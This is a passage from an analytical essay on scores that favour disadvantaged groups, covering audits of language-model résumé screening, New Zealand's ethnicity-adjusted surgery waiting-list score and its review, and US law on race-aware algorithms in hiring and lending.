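Bias reversal requires a model trained on the outcomes of a prejudiced manager's hires, and the language models in these audits had no such data from the employer. None of the audits varied the prejudice behind the training data to see whether the favoured group's scores rose with it, which researchers would have to do to find bias reversal.

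One of Wang and colleagues' findings resembles bias reversal. Post-trained models gave women and Black candidates more credit than others for the same skills and experience, as an employer might if he thought they had overcome more to get them. When information about experience was missing, the models penalised these groups instead. The models might have learned this reasoning from text, which would be a different process from fitting a formula to selected hires.

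### What matched résumés leave out

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added résumés with no name, because a score gap between two names does not show whether one name raised the score or the other lowered it. Some models scored named résumés higher than nameless ones, whatever race or sex the name suggested, while others scored them lower.

Matched résumés also leave out the differences among real applicants. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, gave models about 10,000 real applications without names. GPT-4o scored 65.9 per cent of Black applicants at or above its median, compared with 68.5 per cent of White and 76.6 per cent of Asian applicants. A model could therefore favour Black names in a paired audit and still pass a smaller share of Black applicants in practice.

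A paired audit also cannot show whether the favoured score is more accurate. Suppose a model gives a woman 62 and a man 60 for the same résumé. Her higher score may be right if women with that résumé do slightly better at work than men with it, but the gap is an error if they do equally well. Because the applicants are invented, there is no job performance to compare with the scores.

Anzenberg and colleagues found that the hiring model made by their employer, Eightfold, was more accurate than the general-purpose models they tested. But they counted an applicant as successful if the hiring firm advanced them, for example to an on-site interview or an offer. This measures how well a model predicts employers' decisions, which may be prejudiced, rather than how well the people it favours do the work.

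## A deployed system: ethnicity in New Zealand's surgery waiting lists

Between 2020 and 2024, hospitals in New Zealand decided whom to call first for surgery using a score that deliberately favoured disadvantaged groups. The Equity Adjustor Score ranked patients by clinical priority, time on the waiting list, location, the deprivation of their area, and ethnicity. It favoured Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people, and Pacific people, whose families come from islands such as Samoa and Tonga. Staff set the points by hand rather than training the score on past decisions, so bias reversal could not arise, but they had little evidence for deciding how large the bonus should be.

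### From one clinic to a whole hospital

Auckland's health board began using the first version of the score for urology patients in the second half of 2020, according to Johnston's *Amid uproar, PM stands by equity tool*. *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (Health New Zealand, 2024), an expert panel's review of the score, gives 31 October 2022 as the date Auckland extended it to all its lists for planned procedures. Health New Zealand's *The ethics of factoring equity into clinical priority-setting* says Auckland introduced an updated version in February 2023, which may be why news reports usually give that date. Two specialties in Northland adopted the score in April 2023, and the Southern district launched a similar tool in May.

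Auckland had tried simpler methods first, and Vykopal (2022) describes their problems in *Proposed pro-equity prioritisation model for planned care*. Doctors put each patient in a clinical category from P1, the most urgent, to P4, the least. One method moved Māori and Pacific patients from P4 up to P3. Because these patients had often waited a long time, they went ahead of Māori and Pacific patients already in P3 with more urgent conditions. Another method added 30 days to the waiting time of every Māori and Pacific patient. This moved them up within their category, but it did little for those in P4, because hospitals short of operating time often never reached that category.

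The score avoided both problems by adding points as patients waited, until even a P4 patient reached the front. A patient who had waited long enough could therefore overtake someone with a more urgent condition. Vykopal listed this as a risk and warned that it could make high-priority patients wait as long as the recommended limit.

### What the points were worth

Staff used the score after a specialist had agreed to operate and had chosen a category. It set the order of the list, and booking staff phoned everyone above a threshold. Nobody lost the right to an operation because of the score, but some people got the call later. *Equity Adjustor Implementation Guidelines* (Khokhar, 2022) gives an example with 600 people waiting and 25 operations a week. If staff book four weeks ahead, 100 people should have a date at any time, so the threshold is the score of the hundredth person. Raising one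 group's scores therefore pushes someone else below the threshold.

Health New Zealand's *Equity Adjusted Risk Score* (2021), which covers the urology version, gives the clearest scoring examples. Patients earned a fixed number of points each day from a set day onward, and Māori and Pacific patients earned one extra point a day.

| Category | Points start on day | Points per day, others | Points per day, Māori and Pacific | Day of reaching 60 points, others | Day of reaching 60 points, Māori and Pacific |
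|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| P2 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 39 | 34 |
| P3 | 50 | 2 | 3 | 79 | 69 |
| P4 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 159 | 129 |

A Māori P3 patient who has waited 140 days has earned points on 91 of them, for a total of 3 × 91 = 273. A P3 patient who is neither Māori nor Pacific has 2 × 91 = 182 points after the same wait and will not reach 273 until day 186, so ethnicity puts the Māori patient about 46 days ahead. At 60 points, the advantage is only 10 days. In P3 it was always half the number of days on which the Māori patient had earned points, so it grew with time on the list.

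These points also affected how patients in different categories ranked against each other. At day 140, the Māori patient in P3 ranked level with a P2 patient from outside the favoured groups who had waited 110 days. Without the adjustment, he would have ranked level with one who had waited about 80.

By 2022 the formula had become more complicated. For someone who had waited *d* days, it was

score = *S* + *a* *d*₁ + *b* *d*₂ + (*D* − 1)*d*/50 + 20 if the patient lived outside Auckland

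where *d*₁ is the number of days at an initial rate *a*, *d*₂ is the number at a faster rate *b*, and *D* runs from 1 for the least deprived areas to 10 for the most. Ethnicity has no term of its own. It affected the starting score *S*, the two rates and the day on which the faster rate began, all of which also varied with the specialty and the clinical category.

Khokhar works through the case of a Māori P2 patient who lived outside Auckland in an area with *D* = 9 and had waited 436 days. The score is

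160 + (1.6 × 35) + (7 × 401) + (0.16 × 436) + 20 ≈ 3,113

Deprivation adds about 70 points. Patients who have been on the list for more than a year gain 7 points a day, so for them deprivation is worth about 10 days of waiting. Living outside Auckland is worth 3 days. These two factors therefore hardly mattered, although officials could correctly say that the score had five factors.

The Southern tool gave these factors very different weights. Its formula was

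score = 0.4 × (days waited / target days) + 0.3 × *D* + emergency or rural points + 1 if Māori or Pacific

For a routine operation the target was 112 days, so a patient gained one point for every 280 days of waiting (112/0.4). A Māori patient who had just joined the routine list scored the same as an otherwise identical patient, neither Māori nor Pacific, who had waited 280 days. But the gap between the least and most deprived areas was worth 2.7 points, or 756 days. The effect was probably much smaller in practice, because the tool was optional and managers encouraged staff to use it to choose between routine patients who had already waited a similarly long time.

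### The case for counting ethnicity

Supporters argued that the existing lists treated people unequally. Māori and Pacific patients waited longer for surgery and were more likely to have it cancelled, according to Auckland's annual report for 2021, quoted in Newshub's *Indefensible or necessary* (2023). Morgan Edwards, president of the New Zealand Society of Anaesthetists, told Newshub that the tool was an attempt to achieve more equity "rather than give any advantages".

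Part of the delay may come before a patient joins the list. The expert panel cites evidence that Māori have poorer access to family doctors and are more likely to wait a long time for a first specialist appointment. Time on the waiting list is counted only after that appointment. The 46-day advantage in the example would have made the two patients' total waits equal if the Māori patient had taken 46 days longer to reach a specialist. It would have been an over-correction if both had reached one equally quickly.

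The doctors' categories may be biased too. The panel describes a 2006 study of heart bypass patients in which Māori and Pacific people had slightly higher clinical scores than others, though the researchers doubted that the gap fully reflected their greater need. The higher scores also did not lead to higher priority. A score that uses the doctors' categories unchanged can only partly correct such errors.

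### The objections

The dispute became public in June 2023, when Newstalk ZB reported that Auckland surgeons now had to consider ethnicity and that some were unhappy. One unnamed surgeon was "disgusted", according to RNZ's *Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists* (2024). The National Party, then in opposition, declared the same morning that "Race Has No Place In Surgical Decisions", and the smaller ACT party launched a campaign to "end race-based waitlists" (RNZ, 2023). Shane Reti, National's health spokesman and a doctor, argued that health need alone should decide the order of patients. ACT's leader, David Seymour, objected to the government treating people differently according to their ancestry.

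Officials replied that clinical need did come first. Health New Zealand's *Your request for official information* (2023) says that doctors first put patients into categories and that the tool then helped to order people within each category. This is a good answer when two patients are in the same category and have waited equally long, because nothing in the record shows that either needs the operation more. It is weaker when a patient has waited 45 days longer than the person placed ahead of him, and it fails when someone in a lower category is placed ahead of someone in a higher one.

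The officials acknowledged that a few such cases might have occurred early on, and wrote that checks now prevented them. But the panel plotted the urology settings from December 2023, three months after that letter, and found that the settings still allowed such cases. After 145 to 160 days, a Māori patient in P3 would overtake a P1 patient from outside the favoured groups who had joined the list on the same day. The panel noted that most P1 patients would have had a booking by then. However, in February 2021 one P1 patient on the urology list had been waiting for 241 days.

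### Could deprivation do the same work?

Many people who disliked ranking by ethnicity would have accepted extra points for patients from poor areas. These points would help many Māori and Pacific patients, as well as poor patients from other groups.

Health officials answered that poverty does not explain the whole gap. According to their 2023 letter, Māori in the least deprived areas live more than six years less than people there who are neither Māori nor Pacific, and the gap is the same in the most deprived areas. Maxine Ronald, a general surgeon in Northland, makes a similar argument in the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Equity adjustor tool a step in the right direction*. She cites breast cancer research in which survival was the same for Māori women from rich and poor areas but differed between those areas for other women.

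This is good evidence that ethnicity predicts health even after allowing for the wealth of an area, but it is less useful for deciding how to order a surgery list. A gap in life expectancy can come from housing, smoking, late diagnosis or poor treatment, so it does not show that Māori patients wait longer for an operation than equally deprived patients with the same condition. The deprivation index also describes small areas, not individuals. Vykopal warned that it would misjudge people in social housing in affluent suburbs, so some of the gap within "rich" areas may reflect poverty that the index misses.

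The Auckland score's developers never compared waiting times by ethnicity and deprivation together, which would have been a direct test. In the Southern district, the developers cut the weight on ethnicity from 15 to 10 per cent because they noticed it overlapped with deprivation, but they judged the size of the overlap by eye. The panel still concluded that acting on deprivation alone would not be enough, because the different kinds of disadvantage have separate effects that can compound.

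A further objection, which Vykopal calls "the flaw of averages", applies to either kind of bonus. Extra points get a Māori patient into hospital sooner if he has a car, a flexible job and a good family doctor, because he can take the first date on offer, but a patient without transport or childcare may have to turn that date down. The group's average wait could fall to match everyone else's while the patients the designers most wanted to help waited as long as before. Vykopal therefore recommends tracking the longest waits in each group and combining the score with practical help, such as staff who guide patients through the system.

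### What the expert panel found

Chris Hipkins, then the Labour prime minister, had asked his health minister to make sure the tool had not replaced one form of discrimination with another. Health New Zealand commissioned a review from a panel chaired by Rod Jackson, a professor of epidemiology at the University of Auckland. The other members were mostly doctors, and several worked for Health New Zealand. The panel interviewed the teams in both regions, examined their data and documents, and commissioned reports on ethics and on how the health system sets priorities. It organised its findings using RE-AIM, a standard framework that covers whom a programme reaches, whether it works, who adopts it, how faithfully they carry it out and whether it lasts.

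The panel could not tell whether either tool had reduced inequality. One chart that supporters often used showed the longest waits in P4 becoming equal across ethnic groups soon after Auckland introduced the score. Other charts in the same set showed mixed results or improvements that did not last, and some of the improvements began before the score did. The P4 chart is also weak evidence because Auckland had so few P4 patients, only 35 across all its specialties in July 2022.

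Earlier figures from urology are no clearer. In May 2020, before the score was introduced, Māori patients on the P4 list had been waiting an average of 103 days, and patients who were neither Māori nor Pacific had been waiting 100. In February 2021 the averages were 122 and 119, so the gap was still 3 days. Among P3 patients, Māori went from waiting 3 days less than others to waiting 9 days less. The averages also varied a lot from month to month. For Pacific patients in P3, the average rose from 60 days in November to 100 in February.

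Even a large and steady improvement would have been hard to attribute to the score. Auckland had also hired staff to help Māori and Pacific patients through the system, the hospitals were recovering from the pandemic, and a national taskforce had told every district to reduce long waits. No control group had all of these conditions without the score. Two neighbouring districts never adopted it, but they differed from Auckland in how doctors assigned categories and whom they accepted for surgery. Auckland could have created a control group by introducing the score in its 25 or so surgical services in a random order over a year. Instead, it applied the score to all of them at once, three months after Vykopal had described the model as untested and recommended a pilot.

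Staff did not always follow the score either, which Vykopal called a significant problem in the urology trials. Health New Zealand's working paper *Pro-equity prioritisation* warns that the final booking order could easily undo the adjustment, because poverty and distance affect whether a patient can accept a date at short notice. Managers can similarly undo a balanced shortlist of job applicants. If waits had not changed, departures from the score alone could have been the reason, and the result would have been weak evidence of what the points would do if staff followed them.

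The panel found no evidence that anyone was refused care or got worse care, but hospitals do not routinely record harm to people on waiting lists, and neither team had collected data on it. With a fixed number of operations, moving some patients forward must make others wait longer. Nobody knows how much longer they waited or whether any of them got sicker as a result.

The clearest findings concern how the teams built the tools. Neither team calculated its points from data on who waited longer and by how much. The Auckland team started with general impressions, then adjusted the settings by experiment, looking at charts and talking to staff. Neither team sought help from specialist statisticians, planned in advance how to measure success, or documented how it developed its tool. Auckland also kept no record of what it changed and when. The panel also reports that the northern staff it interviewed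 could not fully describe how the score worked.

In the Southern district, the first proposal gave ethnicity 40 per cent of a ten-point score. On the final formula's scale, that would have equalled 1,120 days of waiting on the routine list. The developers settled on 10 per cent after seeing that this weight doubled or tripled the number of Māori and Pacific people among the 700 patients at the top of the list, an increase they thought was about right. They had meant waiting time and urgency to make up 40 per cent of the score, but a routine patient earned only 1.3 points in a year of waiting, less than a patient from a moderately deprived area received on the first day.

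### Its view of the ethics and the law

The panel nevertheless concluded that adjusting for ethnicity is "legally and ethically justifiable" where there are demonstrable inequalities. Monique Jonas and Dana Wensley, who wrote the ethics briefing, went further and called an equity adjustor "ethically required" given the country's health statistics. For its legal conclusion, the panel relied on a 2022 statute that obliges the health service to pursue equal health outcomes, and on the Bill of Rights Act 1990, under which good-faith measures to help groups disadvantaged by discrimination do not count as discrimination.

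Such measures must also be rational and proportionate to the disadvantage. On this point the panel's legal view is hard to reconcile with its technical findings, because a hospital that has not measured the disadvantage cannot show that 46 days, or 280, is a proportionate response to it. The panel defended the general idea of an adjustment, but its reasoning does not establish that either set of points was lawful.

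Māori also had a separate claim under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 founding agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Auckland's working group wanted to give Māori more points than Pacific patients for this reason. In their letter of September 2023, the officials denied that the tool included an additional Treaty factor. But the panel found that Māori generally started with more points than Pacific patients in every category except P1, and gave the Treaty as the reason.

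### Recommendations and withdrawal

The panel made six recommendations, including a national plan for fair access to surgery that would also address the large differences between districts. It advised the two regions to keep using their tools until that plan was ready, but only if they rebuilt them with proper statistical methods and then didn't change the settings until someone had measured the effect.

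It suggested how to calculate the points. Analysts would take everyone on the list on a given date, follow them for a year or more, and estimate how quickly each ethnic group got surgery. They would compare patients with the same clinical category, deprivation, location, age and sex, and allow for those who died while waiting. If Māori patients got surgery at the same rate as similar patients, extra points would have no delay on the list to correct. If they got it at four-fifths of the rate, the designers would know the size of the gap and could repeat the analysis later to see whether they had closed it. The panel acknowledged that this method does not account for how badly people need surgery, and that it can describe unequal assignment to the clinical categories but cannot correct for it. The method also leaves out people who never reached a specialist.

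By the time RNZ reported the findings on 1 August 2024, National led the government and Reti was health minister. Health New Zealand accepted every recommendation except the one to keep the tools running, and told RNZ that "a fundamental relook is required". Northland and the Southern district had already stopped using theirs, and Auckland was to return to its previous system. Reti supported the decision and repeated that health need should come first. Health New Zealand said it would look at how to prioritise waiting lists across the country, but had not decided whether to adopt a new tool.

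Withdrawing the points could in principle have provided a second test, by showing whether the gaps then widened, but it would have had the same weakness as the first because waiting times were changing for everyone. An audit reported by RNZ (2025) found that only about 59 per cent of patients treated in the last three months of 2024 had waited four months or less, and that this share had been falling since 2017. The government's target is 95 per cent by 2030. The auditors warned that efforts to shorten waits could make access more unequal if Health New Zealand did not also plan for equity.

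## Whether the law permits scores that favour a group

Unlike New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act, neither the US Constitution nor the main American statute on job discrimination has a general exception for measures that help disadvantaged groups. An American employer that favours a racial group therefore has to rely on court decisions. Its legal position is much weaker if it adds points to people's scores than if it removes a source of bias while building the score, even if both methods would pick the same people.

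### Adjusting test scores

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and an employer that tries to avoid one can face a claim of the other. For example, if a score rejects most Black applicants, they may have a disparate impact claim, but if the employer raises their scores to avoid that, white applicants may claim disparate treatment.

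In 1991 Congress banned the most direct adjustments. As Bent explains, an employer may not use race, sex or another protected trait as a reason to add or deduct points on a job test, set a separate pass mark, or change the result in any other way. A federal appeals court gave two examples in 2001: adding ten points to every Black candidate's score, and changing scores so that each racial group has the same average. Rescaling features within groups and reject option classification do much the same thing, so an employer could not safely apply either to a test. The ban has no exception for accurate corrections. In the earlier example, past bias had taken 4 points off B's and C's records. Adding those points back would rank everyone correctly, but it would be illegal if the records were test scores and the groups were racial.

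The ban also covers adjustments that favour neither group overall. Bent imagines a city that promotes firefighters on a written test and a field test. The city finds that the written test predicts success well only for white candidates, and the field test only for non-white ones. It therefore wants to weight the written test at 75 per cent for white candidates and 25 per cent for the others. Someone with 90 on the written test and 60 on the field test would then score 82.5 if white and 67.5 if not. For someone with the opposite results, the two scores would swap. The ban prevents the city from using these weights, even though they may be the most accurate available.

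Courts have been more flexible about sex in tests of strength and stamina. Bent cites a 2016 decision that accepted different fitness standards, such as 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, because men and women differ physically and the two standards were equally demanding. An employer would struggle to make that argument about résumé scores.

The court that objected to the ten-point bonus also let Chicago treat close scores as ties, because the city did so for candidates of every race. This supports the partial ranking that Salem, Desai and Gupta propose, in which a firm draws lots between candidates whose score ranges overlap. But if the designer widens or shifts a range because of the applicant's race, the firm may still be altering a result based on race.

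It is unclear whether a program that reads résumés counts as a test. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) suggests that a program might not be a test if it relies on historical data, such as a résumé, instead of measuring how applicants perform on set tasks. A program that scores a video interview or an online game looks much more like a test.

If the program is not a test, the general ban on disparate treatment still applies. The Supreme Court recognised an exception for voluntary affirmative action in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), where the employer had reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers. To qualify, a plan must address a "manifest racial imbalance" in traditionally segregated jobs and must not unnecessarily harm other workers' interests. Bent considers this the most promising defence for a race-aware algorithm. It would not protect an adjusted test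 score, because the 1991 ban applies even to a plan that meets these conditions.

### Changing a score after seeing the results

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. Almost all the firefighters who would have been promoted were white, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city did not have "a strong basis in evidence" that the exam broke disparate impact law.

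Kim thinks the case does not always forbid an employer to change a score because of its racial effects. On her reading, the city wronged particular firefighters who had spent time and money preparing for an exam that it had promised to use. Future applicants have no such claim to an employer's old methods. The Court itself noted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity.

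The timing of a change to an algorithm could therefore matter a great deal. A firm that finds a racial gap in testing and rebuilds the model for next year's applicants is in a better legal position than one that scores this year's applicants, dislikes the list and rescales it. But Kim's reading relies heavily on the candidates' disappointed expectations. A court could instead stress that New Haven acted because of race, and a designer who keeps retraining a model until the racial gap disappears also acts because of race.

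### Where the scholars disagree

Ho and Xiang start from two 2003 cases about the University of Michigan. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Supreme Court struck down an undergraduate admissions system that gave 20 points, on a 150-point scale, to applicants from under-represented minorities. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it upheld the law school's system, which considered race as part of a general judgement of each applicant and gave it no fixed weight. Algorithms work with fixed weights, and Ho and Xiang conclude that many fairness adjustments amount to the kind of points system the Court rejected. Separate cut-offs are the clearest case, since they are equivalent to bonus points.

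Ho and Xiang doubt that an algorithm would be lawful just because race is one input among hundreds, since the Michigan undergraduate system that the Court struck down also counted grades, test scores, essays, athletics and much else. Good intentions would not make the algorithm lawful either. In *Parents Involved* (2007), the Court rejected a Seattle scheme that used race as a tiebreaker to keep popular schools integrated, although the scheme could favour white or non-white pupils depending on the school.

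They would rather rely on government contracting cases, in which courts have allowed a government body to use explicit racial preferences to remedy its own past discrimination. The body needs strong evidence of how much it contributed to the present gap, and the size of the preference has to match that contribution. Suppose a city's past discrimination lowered a group's scores by 4 points, and poor schooling elsewhere lowered them by another 2. On this argument, the city could perhaps justify adding 4 points, but not 6. It would have to prove the 4-point figure, which is hard for a city that has outcomes only for the people it hired.

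Kim objects that few governments will collect evidence of their own past discrimination, since it would expose them to lawsuits. Courts also require proof that the discrimination was intentional, and a statistical gap does not prove intent. Her main objection is that Ho and Xiang, like Bent, assume race-aware methods discriminate against white people when they ask whether affirmative action law can justify them. Kim argues that many of these methods do not discriminate, and so do not need that justification.

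Suppose an employer finds that supervisors rated Black workers lower than equally productive white workers, and removes those ratings from the training data. White applicants may now have a smaller chance of promotion, but Kim argues that they were never entitled to the advantage that biased ratings gave them. She also considers it lawful to collect more data on an under-represented group, or to predict patients' illnesses instead of their medical spending, which understates Black patients' needs. The employer or hospital does not use anyone's race to decide how to treat that person in any of these cases.

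The two articles disagree less than it first seems. Kim accepts that rules aimed at equal acceptance rates are probably unlawful, whether they use separate cut-offs or transformed scores, and concedes that Ho and Xiang may be right about the particular examples they analyse. Both articles also consider the legality of methods that use race only in training uncertain. Ho and Xiang see less legal risk in these methods than in explicit adjustments, but warn that a court may treat proxies as stand-ins for race and may ask why the designer chose a method that reduces accuracy. Kim thinks such a method is easier to defend if the designer can explain each change, for example by showing that a feature was unreliable, than if software removes features automatically until the gap closes.

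They differ more clearly over choosing inputs. Ho and Xiang include some methods of selecting features among the adjustments at legal risk, whereas Kim treats removing an unfair or irrelevant feature as an ordinary part of building a model. If Kim is right, an employer could use a design like Isley and colleagues' rubric, which tries to keep bias out through the choice of inputs, without having to prove any past discrimination.

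They also disagree about giving the model each applicant's race so that other facts can count differently for different groups. Kim's example is that unstable housing might predict reoffending well for white defendants but poorly for Black ones. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court suggested testing whether a protected trait caused a decision by changing one thing at a time and seeing if the outcome changes. A model that uses race in this way could easily fail that test. Kim argues that the right comparison for software is instead with the model the designers would have built if they had not considered race, and nobody knows which model that would have been. Removing one person from the training data can change someone else's result, so a rejected applicant cannot show that she would otherwise have succeeded.

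This argument may also protect models designed to exclude Black people, since a Black applicant suing over such a model would face the same uncertainty. Kim avoids that result by finding causation where the designers intended to exclude a group or to reach fixed proportions, so her answer depends mostly on the designers' purpose. She also points out that a race-aware model may help some white applicants while it hurts others. That is true of the firefighters' weights too, but it is a poor defence after *Bostock*, where the Court reasoned that an employer who discriminates against individual men and individual women is still liable even if the two groups fare equally overall.

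The following table applies these arguments to race in hiring.

| Method | Where the designer uses race | Probable legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Better data, a fairer label, removing a biased rating | In deciding how to build the model | Strong, especially on Kim's view |
| Relabelling, reweighting or a constraint | In training | Uncertain, and weaker if the aim is equal acceptance rates |
| Race as an input that changes other weights | For each applicant | Disputed, and illegal if the score is a test |
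| Bonus points, separate cut-offs, rescaling | For each applicant | Illegal for tests and very risky otherwise |
| Quota | For each applicant | Unlawful unless the employer has a valid affirmative action plan |

An employer worried about lawsuits would have reason to prefer a training constraint to separate cut-offs for each group, even though Lipton and colleagues proved that the cut-offs are at least as accurate.

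### After the Harvard case

Bent, Ho and Xiang, and Kim all wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court found the admissions systems of Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful. The Court held that the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, were too vague for judges to measure, and that favouring some applicants disadvantages others when places are limited. A university can therefore no longer rely on *Grutter*, and a racial bonus in an admissions score would almost certainly fail in court. Bonuses for low income, like those in the Chilean study, are much safer because income is not a protected trait.

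The decision fits Ho and Xiang's prediction that the admissions cases offered algorithms little protection. It also left their alternative formally open, because the Court still recognised an interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. A city would need evidence about its own past decisions, not just a general gap between groups.

The effect on Kim's argument is harder to judge. Her distinction between being aware of race and classifying people by race does not depend on *Grutter*. A federal appeals court drew a similar distinction in 2023, when it upheld changes to admissions at a selective public school in Virginia. The changes used no information about applicants' race, although officials had hoped for a more diverse intake. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2024. However, in the Harvard decision, the Court warned universities not to do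 indirectly what they may not do directly. A constraint that makes software search for substitutes for race until acceptance rates are equal looks a lot like what the Court warned against.

The ruling does not directly govern private employers. But Justice Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that the statute applied to Harvard uses almost the same words as Title VII. An employer relying on *Weber* now has to expect challengers to argue that the two statutes should mean the same thing.

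### If nobody meant to favour the group

An employer whose outcome model favours a group by accident may still be breaking the law. In the original worked example, the group-aware model scored disadvantaged applicants at 0.7 and advantaged applicants with the same file at 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.65, an advantaged applicant would have got the job if she had belonged to the other group. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an openly sex-based policy is disparate treatment even without a hostile motive, so the employer may not be able to defend itself by saying that it never meant to prefer anyone.

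Arguing that the model treats group membership only as a useful predictor would not help much either. Ho and Xiang describe pension cases in which the Supreme Court did not let employers charge women more, or pay them less, on the ground that women live longer on average, even though the longevity figures were correct. The employer with the reversed score has a weaker case, because its prediction that the disadvantaged applicants will do better is wrong.

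The group-blind version gives everyone with that file 0.63, so it doesn't treat anyone differently because of their group. It might still accept one group more often if files differ between groups, and rejected applicants might try a disparate impact claim. The employer would normally answer that its score predicts performance. But it could test that only on people the old manager had hired, and those results would be weak evidence about everyone who applied.

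### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from treating applicants differently by race or sex, so a separate cut-off for Black borrowers would ordinarily break it. Unlike Title VII, however, the Act has an explicit exception for special purpose credit programmes, which lenders can set up for an economically disadvantaged class of people or to meet special social needs. These programmes can be authorised by law, or run by a non-profit organisation or a for-profit lender.

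Until 2026, a for-profit lender could define its programme by race or sex if the programme was reasonably aimed at people who would probably be refused, or offered worse terms, under the lender's usual standards. The bank in the earlier model of lending, which lent only to people with a repayment chance above 0.8, might have used such a programme to lend to disadvantaged borrowers with a 0.7 chance, whose credit scores would have risen on average.

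The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed this in a rule it issued on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. A for-profit lender may no longer define a programme by race, colour, national origin or sex. For other protected traits, such as age, it must show that each participant would have been refused credit because of that trait. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that these demands make the programmes practically impossible. The requirement for each participant is difficult to meet because the lender has to know what would have happened to that person without the trait, which usually means knowing how large the bias is.

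In the rule, the Bureau also "affirmatively stated" that the Act does not cover disparate impact, after removing the old effects test from its regulation, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The final text, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, describes the amendments as clarifying duties that the statute already imposes. NCLC replies that regulators had accepted disparate impact claims for nearly 50 years, during which Congress amended the Act several times without ruling them out.

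Lenders now face less legal risk from a neutral rule that burdens one group, so they have less reason to fix a biased score. They may also face more risk if they try. Under the new official commentary, neutral criteria count as discrimination if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. A parity constraint that helps Black borrowers by rewarding features common among them could fit that description, even if the finished model never uses race. Choosing neighbourhoods for a credit programme because of their racial make-up could also fit.

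Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and several states have their own lending laws. A judge could also find that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact despite the rule, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in the federal court in Washington to have the rule set aside. According to NCLC, the complaint alleges that parts of the rule contradict the statute, that the Bureau's cost analysis was inadequate, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. It also objects that the public had only 32 days to comment on the proposal, which still drew more than 60,000 comments. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes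 that the final rule was largely unchanged from the proposal.

### Colorado's exemption for diversity

In 2024 Colorado passed a law, SB 24-205, that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The definition included unintentional differences in impact, but exempted systems used to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

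Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. It argued mainly on free speech grounds, and Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes its complaint that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI also claimed the law burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

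Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on the equal protection claim. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. The Justice Department argued that a duty to prevent unintended differences pushes companies to discriminate, and that the exemption openly permitted a favoured kind of discrimination.

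The argument about the duty would apply well beyond Colorado, because Title VII also makes employers liable for unintended differences and so gives them a reason to consider race. Justice Scalia raised this possible conflict with equal protection in *Ricci*, and the Court left it unresolved. Colorado could use Kim's distinction to reply that a company can often reduce a difference by improving its data or choosing a better label, without sorting anyone by race.

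The Justice Department describes the exemption as covering "discriminatory algorithms", which makes it sound broader than it was. Widening a pool of applicants is different from choosing among them, and Kim notes that courts have accepted efforts to diversify an applicant pool as lawful. An employer that used the exemption to justify bonus points would still have had to comply with Title VII, which a state cannot waive. Even so, the law was easy for opponents to attack because it named diversity as an acceptable purpose.

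The case stopped soon after it began. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on April 27 with the parties' agreement, bars the state from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to make that request, and can amend its complaint.

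Colorado then replaced the law. The governor signed SB 26-189 on May 14, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives its starting date as January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, along with compulsory risk programmes and impact assessments, and focuses on telling people about automated decisions (Davis Polk, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, 2026). Someone who is refused a job or a loan must get a plain-language account of the part the system played, and can ask to correct inaccurate data about them but not a score or a prediction (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). An applicant can therefore ask to correct a wrongly recorded income, but has no remedy under this law if the model underrates their group.

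Now that the duty is gone, the Justice Department has much less to challenge on equal protection grounds. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported in October that enforcement remained suspended. The state held a hearing on its draft rules on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final version only shortly before January 1. The new law may therefore take effect while the state is still unable to enforce it.

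### Is the unadjusted score the accurate one?

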